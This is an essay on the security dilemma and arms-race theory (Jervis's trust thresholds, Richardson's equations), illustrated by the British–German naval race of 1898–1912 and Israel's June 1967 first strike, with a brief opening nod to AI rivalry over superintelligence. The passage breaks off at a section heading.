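# Arms races, preemption and defensive escalation among rival powerful agents

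## What the security dilemma is, and how rivals answer a stronger power

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to feel safe make another side less safe, and the other side responds in kind. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain why governments that want only to be left alone can still end up in arms races, in which each side builds up because the other does, and sometimes in wars. The reasoning applies to any powerful rivals with no higher authority to keep the peace, from Greek city-states to nuclear powers. Writers on AI now apply it to the contest over superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), because a rival that expects to lose that contest permanently has strong reasons to act early.

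### Where the fear comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side without belonging to any higher unit. Such groups have to worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of their neighbours. The neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts the cycle again. In Herz's account, anarchy is enough to cause this cycle, even if no group is an aggressor. Anarchy in this literature means the absence of an authority above the parties.

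The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people in wartime see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find two parties that were each half right, one too wilful and one too proud, in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield traced this predicament to a failure of imagination. A government knows its own peaceful intentions and cannot grasp that its neighbour cannot see them. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, call this the "other minds problem" and add that governments make it worse by keeping secrets and deceiving each other. Butterfield thought that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming it, according to *'To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz and the nuclear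 age.

A government also cannot infer a rival's intentions from its weapons alone, since many weapons serve both attack and defence. Booth and Wheeler give the example of American missile defence, which could serve either purpose. The administration of George W. Bush presented it as protection against a small attack by Iran or North Korea. Russian and Chinese planners saw it as a shield that the United States could use after a nuclear first strike, to stop the few surviving missiles fired in retaliation.

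Most later work starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's version of the theory, set out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis pointed out that a household can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbours, but states have few measures so harmless. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Even a state that trusts its neighbour today has to consider how the neighbour's next government might act.

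### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis analysed the problem with two games. In the stag hunt, which he took from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. When the choice is whether to arm, a state facing one rival has four possible payoffs: R if both show restraint, T if it arms alone, P if both arm, and S if it alone shows restraint.

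In a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, R is the best of the four payoffs, so each side prefers restraint if and only if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the best, and each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual build-up. The numbers below are illustrative.

| What happens | Payoff | Stag hunt | Stag hunt, worse fate for the loser | Prisoner's dilemma |
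|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | R | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The state arms alone | T | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | P | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The state alone shows restraint | S | 0 | −4 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma column, arming earns the state 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. If the two play only once, the state therefore does better by arming, however much it trusts its rival. Jervis noted that if they expect to keep playing indefinitely, they can treat the game much like a stag hunt, because each has future cooperation to lose.

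Trust does matter in the stag hunt, and it is possible to say how much of it a state needs. Let p be the probability that the state gives to its rival's restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and arming has pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Here P − S is what a side loses by holding back while its rival arms, and R − T is what it loses by arming against a rival that would have held back. In the first stag hunt column the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3. If S falls to −4 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 6 / (6 + 1), or 6/7, because a side with more to lose by holding back needs more trust in its rival before it does so.

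Raising the required trust from 2/3 to 6/7 can decide whether a government arms. Suppose it sees one chance in five that its rival is a predator that will arm no matter what. It can then be at most 4/5 confident that the rival will hold back. That is enough for it to hold back under the milder payoffs, but under the harsher ones it arms. If the rival is just as peaceful and makes the same calculation, the two end up in an arms race that neither wanted, even though neither is a predator.

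Jervis also thought that the fear of being exploited, the S in the table, is the strongest driver of the dilemma. A hunter who will starve tonight without food goes after the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so its chancellor Metternich claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states. The American quarrel over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was largely a disagreement about S. Opponents believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that one would mean near-certain catastrophe.

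Changing any of the four payoffs can lower the threshold. Starting from 2/3, raising R or S by one point, or lowering T or P by one point, brings it down to 1/2. Jervis gave practical examples. Negotiators can split one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. Some American analysts of the late 1950s wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better, since a less vulnerable rival has less to fear. Inspection affects p directly. Making a mutual build-up worse for both sides also helps, up to a point. If it becomes the worst outcome for both while each would still like to exploit the other, they are playing Chicken, in which a player wins by convincing the other that it will not back down.

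Governments do not always consider every possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked the outcomes if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both built, and concluded in favour of building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Jervis's four situations

These payoffs depend largely on physical conditions. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

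The advantage of offence or defence has two parts, cost and timing. If a state can cancel a rival's extra dollar of attacking forces with fifty cents of defences, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the build-up levels off. If cancelling it takes a dollar and a half, each reaction is larger and the build-up keeps growing. Timing, or the first-strike advantage, is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first, and it governs what happens in a crisis. In 1914 Europe's general staffs believed that whichever army moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation, and Jervis counted that belief among the pressures toward war. The navies, however, expected mines, submarines and coastal guns to defeat an attacker, so they prepared to defend themselves.

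If observers can tell offensive postures from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other and get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons. A ban on those weapons is also an obvious treaty for them to sign. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Jervis's nearest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | A dilemma exists, but peaceful states can usually all be fairly secure. Jervis thought most of history came closest to this. |
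| **Postures differ** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed, so states must watch each other closely. Jervis's example is hypothetical: nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy can easily hunt down. | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves, and attack pays badly. Jervis's example: nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. |

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. No one can block a large nuclear attack, so security comes from second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missiles aimed at cities then count as defensive, because using them first would be suicidal. A shield over one's own cities counts as offensive, because it would let its owner attack without suffering retaliation. Jervis considered missile submarines the best option because one side's submarine missiles are of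 little use against the other side's submarines, so neither side has to match the other's number.

Many people doubt that offensive arms can be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Booth and Wheeler report that strategists would call the distinction meaningless in practice, since a shield helps whoever also carries a sword. Jervis conceded much of this. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which look clearly defensive. But he maintained that the distinction held in some cases, such as fortresses, fixed guns, and the broad Russian railway gauge, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border in either direction. The distinction seems to be a matter of degree, and for some technologies there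 is almost none.

Leaders' beliefs about weapons also matter as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis judged that early twentieth-century Europe had the technology of the doubly stable world. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, but Europe's leaders learned this only by fighting.

### When firmness helps and when it harms

A government that sees a rival arming has to decide how firmly to respond. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two ways of getting this wrong, and *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching note based on the book, compares them.

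In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the target becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and even minor differences can escalate to war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is making concessions. The other state assumes that its threats produced the concession and demands more. When the conceding state finally sets a limit, the other state does not believe it and exceeds it. The spiral model therefore implies that states should conciliate, while the deterrence model implies that they should stand firm.

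Firmness affects predatory and frightened states differently. A predator weighs what it could gain from aggression against what it could lose, and firmness increases the likely losses. A frightened state wants to know whether others mean to attack it, and it takes firmness as a sign that they do. MIT OpenCourseWare gives some guidance on telling the cases apart. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. But some aggressors sincerely forget their own aggressions, and conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when what it wants would enable it to take more.

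States are poor judges of their own part in the security dilemma. They tend to believe that circumstances forced their own harsh acts, and that the other side knows it. Jervis cites an example from the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the alliance was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that a nation which felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO would be evidence of Soviet guilt. British leaders of the 1930s made the opposite mistake, treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances because they were convinced that clumsy hostility had helped to cause the First World War.

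Some spirals happen without misperception. Another MIT OpenCourseWare note uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by mistakes, and distinguishes them from the tragic kind, which comes from security competition itself. The trust threshold shows how the tragic kind can happen, since two governments can arm even when both reason correctly from what they know and have no illusions about their own virtue.

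### Predators and frightened states

The same visible escalation can therefore have two different causes. One is a real predator, a state that plans to gain by taking from others or subjugating them. The other is a group of merely frightened states that mistake each other for predators. In the 1990s, the political scientist Randall Schweller used this distinction to criticise the whole theory. He argued that if a true predator is present, its neighbours are right to arm, and they face a threat rather than a dilemma. If all states want only security, and all of them know it, they have nothing to arm against. Booth and Wheeler partly agree. They say that once a government has concluded that another state is a definite threat, it faces a strategic challenge and is no longer in a security dilemma.

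Charles Glaser's reply distinguishes security-seeking states, which want to keep what they have, from greedy states, which would expand even if they were perfectly safe. Schweller's objection depends on states being able to tell which kind they face, and usually they cannot. The dilemma can arise from the mere possibility that a state is greedy. In the calculation above, a one-in-five chance was enough. A state can also be both greedy and frightened, in which case measures that restrain its expansion also make it more afraid. *Fear factor* (Glaser 2024) applies the distinction to American policy on China and Russia. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with more military strength, clear resolve, and economic and political pressure. If the state is insecure, policymakers have to ask whether those steps will add to the danger.

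Schweller's point is still a useful warning about hindsight, because people can easily describe any arms race as a tragedy of mutual fear, and some were not. Glaser's reply also gives a government no way to determine whether mutual fear is driving its own arms race. Mearsheimer, reviewing Glaser's theory in the journal *Security Studies*, made the related complaint that it prescribes what states should do and does not explain what they actually do.

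Offensive and defensive realists disagree largely about how far states can escape the security dilemma. Both schools assume that states live in anarchy and want to survive. Defensive realists, who build on Kenneth Waltz and Jervis, think that a state can often be secure with moderate forces, that seeking more power tends to unite others against it, and that cooperation is sometimes prudent. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, answer that no state can ever be sure of another's intentions, so the safest course is to gain power whenever the gain justifies the losses and risks. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the more pessimistic view that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Rosato also rejects the idea that the offence–defence balance is the key factor. If that is correct, Jervis's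 four situations differ less than he believed, and technology and treaties offer less relief.

### What rivals do about it

A state facing a power that is stronger, or is trying to become stronger, can respond in several ways, each with different dangers.

Balancing means resisting a stronger power by arming or by forming alliances against it. Most theorists expect states to respond this way, though how often they do is an open question. Jervis argued that governments that expect short wars and decisive attacks must find allies before the fighting starts. Napoleon III went to war with Prussia in 1870 wrongly believing that he had plenty of time to bring in Austria. Other governments learned from his mistake and formed alliances in peacetime, which divided Europe into two rigid camps.

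Surveillance can reduce rivals' uncertainty about each other. Spies, sensors and agreed inspections can build the trust that restraint requires by showing that a rival is holding back, or they can give warning in time to respond. They cannot show what the rival will want in ten years. A watcher who expects an attack may also mistake ordinary activity for signs of one.

Preemption and prevention are both ways of striking first, and people regularly confuse them in public debate. A state preempts when it strikes because it believes an attack is imminent. This decision depends on a threshold similar to the trust threshold. Suppose a state loses 6 in a war if it strikes first, 10 if the enemy does, and nothing if there is peace, and that the enemy will either attack now or not at all. The state then loses less on average by striking if it thinks the chance of attack is above 6/10. If better shelters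 and dispersed aircraft reduce the loss from being struck first to 8, the threshold rises to 6/8. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, so each has more reason to fear an attack if it thinks the other fears one. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Prevention is striking now because the rival is expected to be stronger or more dangerous later, even if no attack is near. The motive is a shift in power combined with the commitment problem, which is that the rising side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its greater power later. Forces that can survive a surprise attack remove most of the case for preemption, but they may do little about prevention, where the worry is what the rival will be able to do in five years. Bismarck once described preventive war as suicide from fear of death, but on another occasion he said that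 no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment.

Sabotage is damage to a rival's capability by covert or limited means. Its aim is usually preventive, to delay a weapon or programme without going to war. Whether it avoids war depends on the victim, who must work out who did the damage and whether more is coming, often while some of the systems needed to find out are not working.

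## The British–German naval race, 1898–1912

In 1898 Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world. Germany's leaders set out to build a battle fleet that they expected would pressure Britain into concessions. Britain instead built more ships, settled its quarrels with France and Russia, and concentrated its fleet at home. By 1912 Germany had largely lost the race and was more isolated diplomatically than in 1898.

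### Tirpitz's plan

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the Imperial Navy Office in 1897, based the German programme on his "risk theory". The theory held that Germany needed a fleet strong enough to deter Britain from fighting, even if it could not beat the Royal Navy, because a victorious Britain would still lose so many ships that it would be at the mercy of other naval powers. Naval strategists of the time commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle, and Tirpitz made that ratio his target.

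According to Epkenhans in *German Naval Strategy in World War I and World War II*, the target rested on Tirpitz's belief that Britain's worldwide commitments would always keep it from bringing its whole fleet into the North Sea, and that it lacked the money and men to keep a lead greater than three to two. In 1899 he assured the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, that Britain would lose "every inclination to attack us" and would let Germany pursue a great overseas policy. Tirpitz also meant the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal global empire, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an entry in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

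Tirpitz obtained his ships through a series of laws. Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* gives the terms of the first four, and Winston Churchill described the last in Parliament (Hansard, 1914).

| Navy law | Main terms |
|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 battleships, with automatic replacement after 25 years |
| 1900 | 38 battleships, with completion by 1920 |
| 1906 | 20 large cruisers instead of 14, and bigger battleships |
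| 1908 | Replacement after 20 years; four capital ships a year for four years, then two a year; 58 capital ships in all |
| 1912 | Three more battleships and two small cruisers |

Capital ships were a navy's largest warships, meaning battleships and, later, the faster battlecruisers. The amendments of 1906 and 1908 raised Germany's planned average yearly spending for 1908–1917 from £11.3 million to £20.4 million, according to the British navy minister's figures in Hansard (1911).

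Tirpitz asked for the fleet in stages because a single request would have offended the German parliament and alarmed Britain. Once parliament had passed a law, it could no longer cut the programme by withholding a year's funding. This made the programme credible but hard to bargain away, and Tirpitz insisted that Germany refuse to negotiate until the fleet was complete. Germany would therefore spend well over a decade with a fleet large enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a fight with it. Tirpitz knew about this danger period, and for some years British inattention kept Germany safe.

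### The Dreadnought and the scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns and a top speed of 21.6 knots. Sondhaus slightly overstates its effect in arguing that it made every earlier design obsolete, wiping out Britain's lead in older ships and letting Germany compete from a more even start. Churchill told the Commons in 1912 that if every dreadnought in the world sank overnight, Britain's naval superiority would be greater than before, because it had so many good older ships. The new design also devalued the battleships that Germany had just built.

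The Liberal government that took office in Britain in December 1905 wanted to spend less on arms and more on social programmes. Its predecessor had ordered four capital ships in 1905–06. The Liberals ordered three in each of the next two years and only two in 1908–09. Germany instead raised its own rate from three a year to four.

The British then began to suspect that Germany was building even faster than its law required. The arms maker Krupp had expanded its works, and the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel, a metal used in guns and armour. Intelligence reports described work on at least two ships not due to be started until April 1909. German law guaranteed their funding, so Tirpitz could begin early at no financial risk. In January 1909 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, confronted the German ambassador with a forecast of at least 13 German capital ships by 1912,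 and possibly 17 or 21. In March the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, admitted to the Commons that "we do not know, as we thought we did" how fast Germany was building. Hansard (1910) records an opponent reading the remark back to him.

In fact German yards had collected materials early for two ships and had started one of them, the *Oldenburg*, only a month early. Around the beginning of 1913, according to Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany*, Churchill counted 14 German armoured ships in service out of the 24 that Germany had provided for since 1906. The higher British forecasts were badly wrong. But Tirpitz had done nothing to dispel the rumours, and the British were right about the direction of his policy, because he was secretly planning another navy law to keep the building rate from falling after 1911.

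British ministers had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six. After the scare, Parliament authorised eight, and Britain had laid down all of them by May 1910, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The table's counts of new dreadnought battleships come from History Learning Site, a teaching site. They exclude battlecruisers and are apparently by year of launch. The spending figures, from Hansard (1911), cover new warships and their guns in the financial year beginning in April of the year shown. The figures for 1910 and 1911 are estimates, and the British figure for 1907 is missing because it is garbled in the online transcript.

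| Year | British dreadnoughts | German dreadnoughts | British spending, £m | German spending, £m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | – | – | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| 1900 | – | – | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 1904 | – | – | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 1905 | – | – | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | – | 5.9 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
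| 1912 | 3 | 2 | – | – |

In 1904 Germany spent a third as much as Britain on new ships. In 1908 and 1909 it spent more than nine-tenths as much, which explains much of the British alarm. Britain then doubled its spending in three years, paying for it with the new taxes of the 1909 "People's Budget". The German government found it much harder to raise revenue, and its spending on new ships almost stopped growing after 1910. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British total, well short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had aimed for.

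### New friends and a fleet at home

Tirpitz had counted on Britain having a scattered fleet and no allies. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in the Entente Cordiale of 1904 and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907. The Admiralty also began to concentrate its ships in home waters in late 1904. These steps undermined the risk theory more thoroughly than the dreadnoughts did. If Britain was on good terms with France and Russia, it had less to fear from them after a costly battle with Germany, and it could keep more of its fleet in the North Sea.

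Historians disagree about how far Britain took these steps because of Germany. Epkenhans treats the German fleet as a cause of Germany's isolation. According to 1914-1918-online, British naval planners worried more about France, Russia and their own budgets until well after 1906. German ships became their main concern only after Japan had destroyed Russia's sea power and the new agreements had eased the older rivalries. On this account, the agreements mainly freed Britain to attend to the German threat, rather than being a response to it. The dates support that view for 1904, but it fits later events less well. In 1905 Germany provoked a crisis over Morocco to split Britain from France, and Britain backed France.

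### The fear of another Copenhagen

In 1807 the Royal Navy attacked Copenhagen, in neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. Many Germans, including the Kaiser and senior officers, feared that Britain would do the same to their fleet at its base in Kiel, as a preventive attack. The fear followed from Tirpitz's own plan to build a fleet that Britain would not dare attack, which gave Britain a reason to attack before the fleet was finished.

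Sir John Fisher, who became the Royal Navy's professional head in October 1904, encouraged the fear. Within weeks he reportedly told King Edward VII that the fleet should sail to Kiel, put two British ships on either side of each German one, and order the Germans to come along quietly. The king supposedly replied that Fisher must be mad. This version comes only from the journalist J. A. Spender, who heard it from Fisher, and no official record of the exact proposal survives. But Lord Selborne, the navy minister, wrote to the prime minister in December that Fisher had proposed something about the fleet at Kiel and "meant it".

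Fisher was probably bluffing. The Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack, and he told the story to a journalist he barely knew, which was a good way to spread it. In April 1905 he urged the foreign secretary to fight Germany alongside France. He claimed that a German port in Morocco would be a vital danger to Britain, but admitted in private that this was "all rot".

The Germans could not know Fisher's intentions, but they had other evidence that Britain might attack. British newspapers with links to him were recommending a strike on the German fleet. In early 1905 a junior navy minister, Arthur Lee, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had read that war had been declared. The Kaiser ordered preparations for a possible British attack that spring. His staffs planned to seize Danish territory if war came, to keep the Royal Navy out of the Baltic,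 and he overruled the army's chief of staff to divert troops to the operation. He also persuaded the tsar to sign a defensive alliance, though the Russian government soon abandoned it.

The British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, found the Germans "ludicrously sensitive". The German ambassador in London wrote that the British "do not realise that we fear them". This was a clear case of Butterfield's predicament, though here one British official was also working to hide his government's peaceful intentions. The threats had some of the effect Fisher wanted. In early 1906 the Kaiser ordered his diplomats to give way over Morocco because, he said, neither his artillery nor his navy was fit for war. But the threats also supported Tirpitz's argument that Germany needed a fleet too strong to attack.

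Britain never carried out the attack, probably in part because it could afford to stay ahead by building more ships and so did not have to choose between striking early and losing its superiority.

### Haldane's visit and Churchill's rule

Some German leaders wanted to stop the race. In December 1908 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, proposed building three ships a year instead of four, which would have delayed some ships without cancelling any. Tirpitz called the proposal a "humiliation", and the Kaiser supported him.

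In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. The German government wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war before it would limit its navy. Britain wanted naval limits but would not promise neutrality, because if it stayed out of a war, Germany would probably defeat France and Russia, and Britain would then face Germany alone. Epkenhans describes each government as asking for the one concession that the other could not safely make. 1914-1918-online concludes that the talks had no chance of success.

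In March 1912 Churchill, by then the navy minister, told Parliament how Britain would react to German building. His speech, in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, set a standard of 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany's existing navy law provided for. For every ship Germany added beyond that law, Britain would lay down two. If Germany cancelled ships, Britain would cancel in proportion. He suggested both countries take a "holiday" from building in 1913, when he otherwise expected Germany to build three ships and Britain five. Germany would save more than £6 million and lose nothing in relative strength.

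In trust-game terms, Churchill was trying to remove the reward for arming alone. His rule needed no treaty and little trust, since each side could watch the other's shipyards. But it would have fixed the German fleet at a level Tirpitz considered useless as leverage. Germany passed its last navy law that June.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

Churchill's rule gave one side's building as a function of the other's. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit during the war, built a general theory of arms races out of such reactions. His model is a pair of equations:

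dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first side's level is changing. The term ky is the first side's reaction to its rival's arms, and k is the strength of that reaction. The term −ax is the restraint from the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own arms. The constant g represents grievances and ambitions, which would make the side arm even if neither side had any weapons. It is negative if the side is content. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the other side.

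Suppose the second side permanently adds one unit of arms. The first side adds k/a units, at which point its extra restraint cancels its extra reaction. The second side then adds l/b units for each of those, so one full round turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. If ab is greater than kl, each round is smaller than the last and the race settles, but if kl is greater, the rounds get larger and the race grows without limit. Jervis's point about the relative cost of attack and defence works in the same way.

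If the two sides are identical and start with equal arms, both equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, and arms level off at x = g/(a − k) as long as k is less than a. With a = 1 and g = 1, a reaction of k = 0.5 gives a final level of 1/0.5, or 2. Raising k to 0.9 gives 1/0.1, or 10. At k = 1 arms grow steadily without limit, and above 1 the growth speeds up. Arms also approach the final level more slowly as k rises. Closing half the remaining gap takes about 1.4 units of time when k is 0.5, and about 6.9 when k is 0.9. A race that will eventually settle can therefore look unstable for a long time.

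Even two contented sides can end up in an arms race. With a = 1, k = 1.2 and g = −1, the balance point is 5, but it is unstable, so both sides disarm if they start below it and arm without limit if they start above it. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is really defensiveness. In his notation, people mistake defensiveness (k) for aggressive intent (g). The spiral model makes much the same claim in words.

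Churchill wanted 1.6 British dreadnoughts for each German one, and Tirpitz wanted two-thirds of a German ship for each British one. Multiplying these ratios gives about 1.07. Since this is above 1, no pair of fleets could have satisfied both men, and in the model the race would never settle. In practice it slowed because Germany ran short of money and turned back to its army.

Richardson tested the model on a different part of the pre-war build-up, the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four budgets totalled £199.2 million in 1909, £204.8 million in 1910, £214.9 million in 1911, £238.7 million in 1912 and £289.0 million in 1913. Because the alliances were similar in size, he assumed that k = l and a = b. The sum of the two equations then predicts that the yearly increase in the total, plotted against the total, will form a straight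 line with slope k − a.

The four yearly increases fell almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. A positive slope means k is greater than a, which is the runaway case. The line reached zero growth at about £195 million, which Richardson interpreted as the amount of arms spending that trade and other co-operation could offset. The excess over that amount roughly doubled each year. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as "incredulous" at how well the line fitted.

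His caution was justified. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because it has only four points and the data leave out Britain. Worse, adding the two alliances together hides whether either was reacting to the other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that the same growth could come from arms industries pushing up spending inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third. Richardson also never specified what the variables should measure, so later researchers could keep adjusting the model to match their own views. Smith finds little evidence from other arms races of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

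The model is more useful for reasoning about what makes a race settle than for forecasting. Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Bülow and Haldane did stop to think, but both failed to change the outcome.

### Leverage, security and the war of 1914

Germany had real security interests at sea. By 1914 it imported between a fifth and a quarter of its food, mostly by ship, and British planners were preparing a blockade. German fears of a surprise British attack on the fleet, like the one at Copenhagen in 1807, were also sincere. But Tirpitz wanted more than safety. In a secret speech to his officers in October 1913, he said it was more honourable for a great nation to fight for its highest aim and go under than to accept a future without glory. He had also hoped since the 1890s that naval expansion would serve a domestic purpose by drawing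 Germans away from socialism.

Epkenhans thinks Germany's final aims were probably unknown even at the time. The evidence best fits what Glaser would call a state that was both greedy and frightened. Germany sought concessions by threat, so its strategy was at least partly predatory, but this falls far short of a plan to conquer Britain. Britain could not have eased Germany's fear without also rewarding its ambition, because the German fleet served both. Jervis pointed out that Britain's own navy had a similar dual purpose.

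It is harder to judge whether the naval race helped cause the First World War. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, holds that British fear of the German fleet contributed heavily to the war's outbreak and spread. But relations improved after 1912, when both governments stopped trying to negotiate about ships. In June 1914 a British squadron visited Kiel, and as it left, its admiral signalled to the German fleet, "Friends today, friends in the future, friends forever!" According to 1914-1918-online, the race did not cause the decision for war, but losing it added to the German elite's panic about their country's decline, and memories of it influenced Britain's decision to fight.

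The race's indirect effects seem more important than its direct ones. It had helped to put Britain on the side of France and Russia, and after Germany lost, it shifted money back to its army. Germany's defence budget rose from £68.2 million in 1912 to £95.4 million in 1913, but Tirpitz did not get the new funds he asked for. The build-up on land therefore contributed most directly to the mobilisations of 1914.

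## Israel's first strike in June 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of its air force on the ground. Within six days Israel had taken Gaza and the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt, the West Bank from Jordan and the Golan Heights from Syria. Three weeks before the attack, Israel's ministers had not expected a war. The attack is a standard example of a first strike made out of fear, though people still disagree about what Israel's leaders feared.

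### From the Sinai build-up to the air attack

Israel and Syria had exchanged fire for months over farmland along their border, and on 7 April Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian aircraft. On 10 May Israeli Prime Minister Levi Eshkol and the army showed ministers a draft plan for a large retaliatory operation against Syria, according to the Israel State Archives' *Security Cabinet meetings between January 3rd and June 4th 1967*. Two days later Eshkol publicly warned Syria that Israel might have to punish it for terrorist attacks.

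Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, put his forces on full alert on 14 and 15 May and began moving troops into Sinai, next to Israel. In the CIA's *The Middle Eastern Crisis* (1967), American analysts thought the threats to Syria had probably prompted him, and that he wanted to restore his standing in the Arab world. He probably also believed his army could now hold off an Israeli offensive, even if it could not defeat Israel. Israeli ministers assumed on 17 May that the move was mainly for show.

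A United Nations force had patrolled the Egyptian side of the border for more than ten years. On 16 May Egypt's chief of staff asked the force's commander to pull his men back from the border, explaining that Egyptian troops were ready to act if Israel attacked any Arab country. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, answered that he would treat a request for partial withdrawal as one for complete withdrawal, because the force could not stand aside to let the two armies fight. Egyptian soldiers began taking over the UN observation posts. On 18 May Egypt asked the whole force to leave, and U Thant agreed the same day, as he recounts in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967). Israel had never allowed UN troops on its side, so the withdrawal left no force between the two armies.

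The UN's departure also left Egypt in control of the Straits of Tiran, Israel's only outlet to the Red Sea. CIA analysts doubted that Nasser had expected to gain this control so quickly. On 22 May he closed the straits to Israeli ships, a step Israel had said it would regard as a cause for war. Israel called up most of its army reserves. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May and soon put its army under Egyptian command. Iraqi troops began moving into Jordan.

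The Israeli cabinet hesitated for almost two weeks. On 23 May it agreed to an American request to allow 48 hours for diplomacy, and on the night of 27 May it argued almost until dawn without agreeing on a plan. On 4 June a large majority voted for a first strike, which Israel launched the next morning. Israel claimed to have destroyed 452 Arab aircraft. CIA analysts checking the claim counted 256 destroyed, and after allowing for aircraft shot down in the air they could account for 63 to 70 per cent of the claimed total. Even the lower number of losses was enough to give Israel control of the air, which largely decided the war.

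### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

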